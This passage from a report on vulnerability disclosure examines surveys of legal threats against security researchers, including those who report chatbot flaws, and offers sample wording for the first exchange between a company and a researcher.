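Three surveys asked researchers about legal threats. A group convened by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) ran the oldest, which is one of Simpson's main sources. The newest appears in Doe and Whittaker's *Under Pressure* (2026).

| Survey | Sample | Experience of threats | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA, 2016 | 414 researchers | No figure | 60 percent cited legal threats as a reason they might not work with a company |
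| Gamero-Garrido and colleagues, 2017 | More than 100 researchers | Almost a quarter had faced legal threats or action | Many considered legal risk a significant concern |
| Doe and Whittaker, December 2025 to January 2026 | 90 researchers and 22 journalists | About half had received a legal threat | 44 percent said that fear of threats had affected their work |

Doe and Whittaker also report a figure of 69 percent for legal threats. This appears to be the share among the 86 people who had received any threat, including from criminals, which would be about 53 percent of the whole sample. They recruited people through their own websites and social media, and people who had been threatened were probably more likely to answer. The difference from 2017 therefore doesn't show that threats have doubled.

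Fear of legal action does not always deter researchers. Among the people in the newest survey who had received a legal threat, 63 percent did not withdraw or change their work. In the NTIA survey, 92 percent of researchers said they generally used some form of coordinated disclosure, so many of those who worried about legal action were reporting flaws anyway. The 44 percent figure also covers fear of criminals, not only of lawyers.

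All of this evidence comes from what researchers said about themselves. None of the surveys compares how many flaws people report to companies that make threats and to companies that don't, and none looks at chatbots separately. When Gamero-Garrido's team recruited experts to ask companies for permission, two withdrew because they feared retaliation from the companies. This is only an anecdote, but it shows deterrence affecting what people did.

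*Research Threats* listed 75 confirmed incidents as of July 6, 2026. It is useful for finding cases but can't show how often reports cause trouble, because it doesn't count the ones that caused none. Its confirmed list has no entries from 2025, so it omits the Burger King complaint and the blackmail remark at Eurostar. It also includes other kinds of disputes, such as a lawsuit by the city of Columbus, Ohio, against a man who had told journalists about data that criminals had stolen from the city.

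### Do hostile replies damage a company's reputation?

Hostile replies can produce bad publicity. The complaint about the Burger King post led to a second round of news coverage, and CISA then quoted it in a government advisory. In 2020, HackerOne removed the voting-app company Voatz from its platform after Voatz clashed with researchers from MIT and withdrew legal protections for outside testers. In 2021, Germany's CDU party filed a criminal complaint against Lilith Wittmann, who had found flaws in its campaign app. The party withdrew the complaint and apologized after a public outcry.

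We can't tell from these cases how often threats backfire, because when a threat works, the researcher keeps quiet and few people hear about it. Some people in Doe and Whittaker's survey withdrew or changed their work, in some cases because an employer didn't want to risk a lawsuit.

There also seems to be no published measurement of the sales or customers companies lose by responding this way. Few people would probably stop buying Whoppers over a copyright notice. The more plausible harm is that researchers stop reporting flaws to the company, as the NTIA survey suggests some might. The company would have trouble noticing this, since it would only see fewer reports.

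### The first exchange

A company's first reply doesn't have to judge the flaw. It should show that a person has read the report and tell the researcher what will happen next. For example:

> Thank you for your report of June 11 about our chatbot. Its reference number is 214, and I will be your contact. We will try to reproduce the problem and will write to you by June 25, even if we have no result by then. Please don't test the order lookup in the meantime. We will not take legal action over testing that followed our disclosure policy. If you plan to publish, please tell me what date you have in mind.

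A lawyer can approve this wording once, in advance, so staff can send it the day a report arrives. The promise to write again matters to researchers. In the NTIA survey, 70 percent of them expected regular updates, while only 15 percent expected a bounty. Those who went public had often become frustrated with the company's communication.

An employee who suspects extortion can still send most of this reply, add the question about payment and privately show the message to a lawyer. If the sender is an extortionist, a polite acknowledgment will have done no harm.

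The researcher's first message should open by stating its purpose: "I found a flaw in your chatbot and am reporting it so that you can fix it. I am not asking for payment." A real name and a link to earlier work help the company check who is writing. The message should then summarize the flaw briefly, list the steps to reproduce it and explain what an attacker could do with it, which is the format GitHub recommends. Bugcrowd asks researchers to be open about how they used AI. Researchers should also confirm that they repeated the attack themselves, because an analyst who has been sorting through reports of invented flaws may otherwise stop reading.

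If the company doesn't advertise a bounty, the researcher shouldn't mention money until the flaw is fixed. The FreeHour students' question about a bounty looked worse because it came in the same email as a deadline.

A dated record protects the researcher if someone later questions their motives. It should include a copy of the disclosure policy as it stood on the day of the test, every message sent, and a log of what the researcher tried and when they stopped. The record also makes following up easier. A private message to an executive will look less like a sales pitch or a threat if it begins with the date of the original report and the address it went to, because the executive can look for the report.

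If that message also fails, the researcher should contact a coordinator, such as CERT/CC or a national cybersecurity center, instead of more executives. An executive is less likely to mistake an email from a public body for blackmail, and the coordinator will have its own record of when it wrote to the company. A researcher who receives a legal threat should stop discussing the matter with the company and consult a lawyer, as 73 percent of the threatened people in Doe and Whittaker's survey did.
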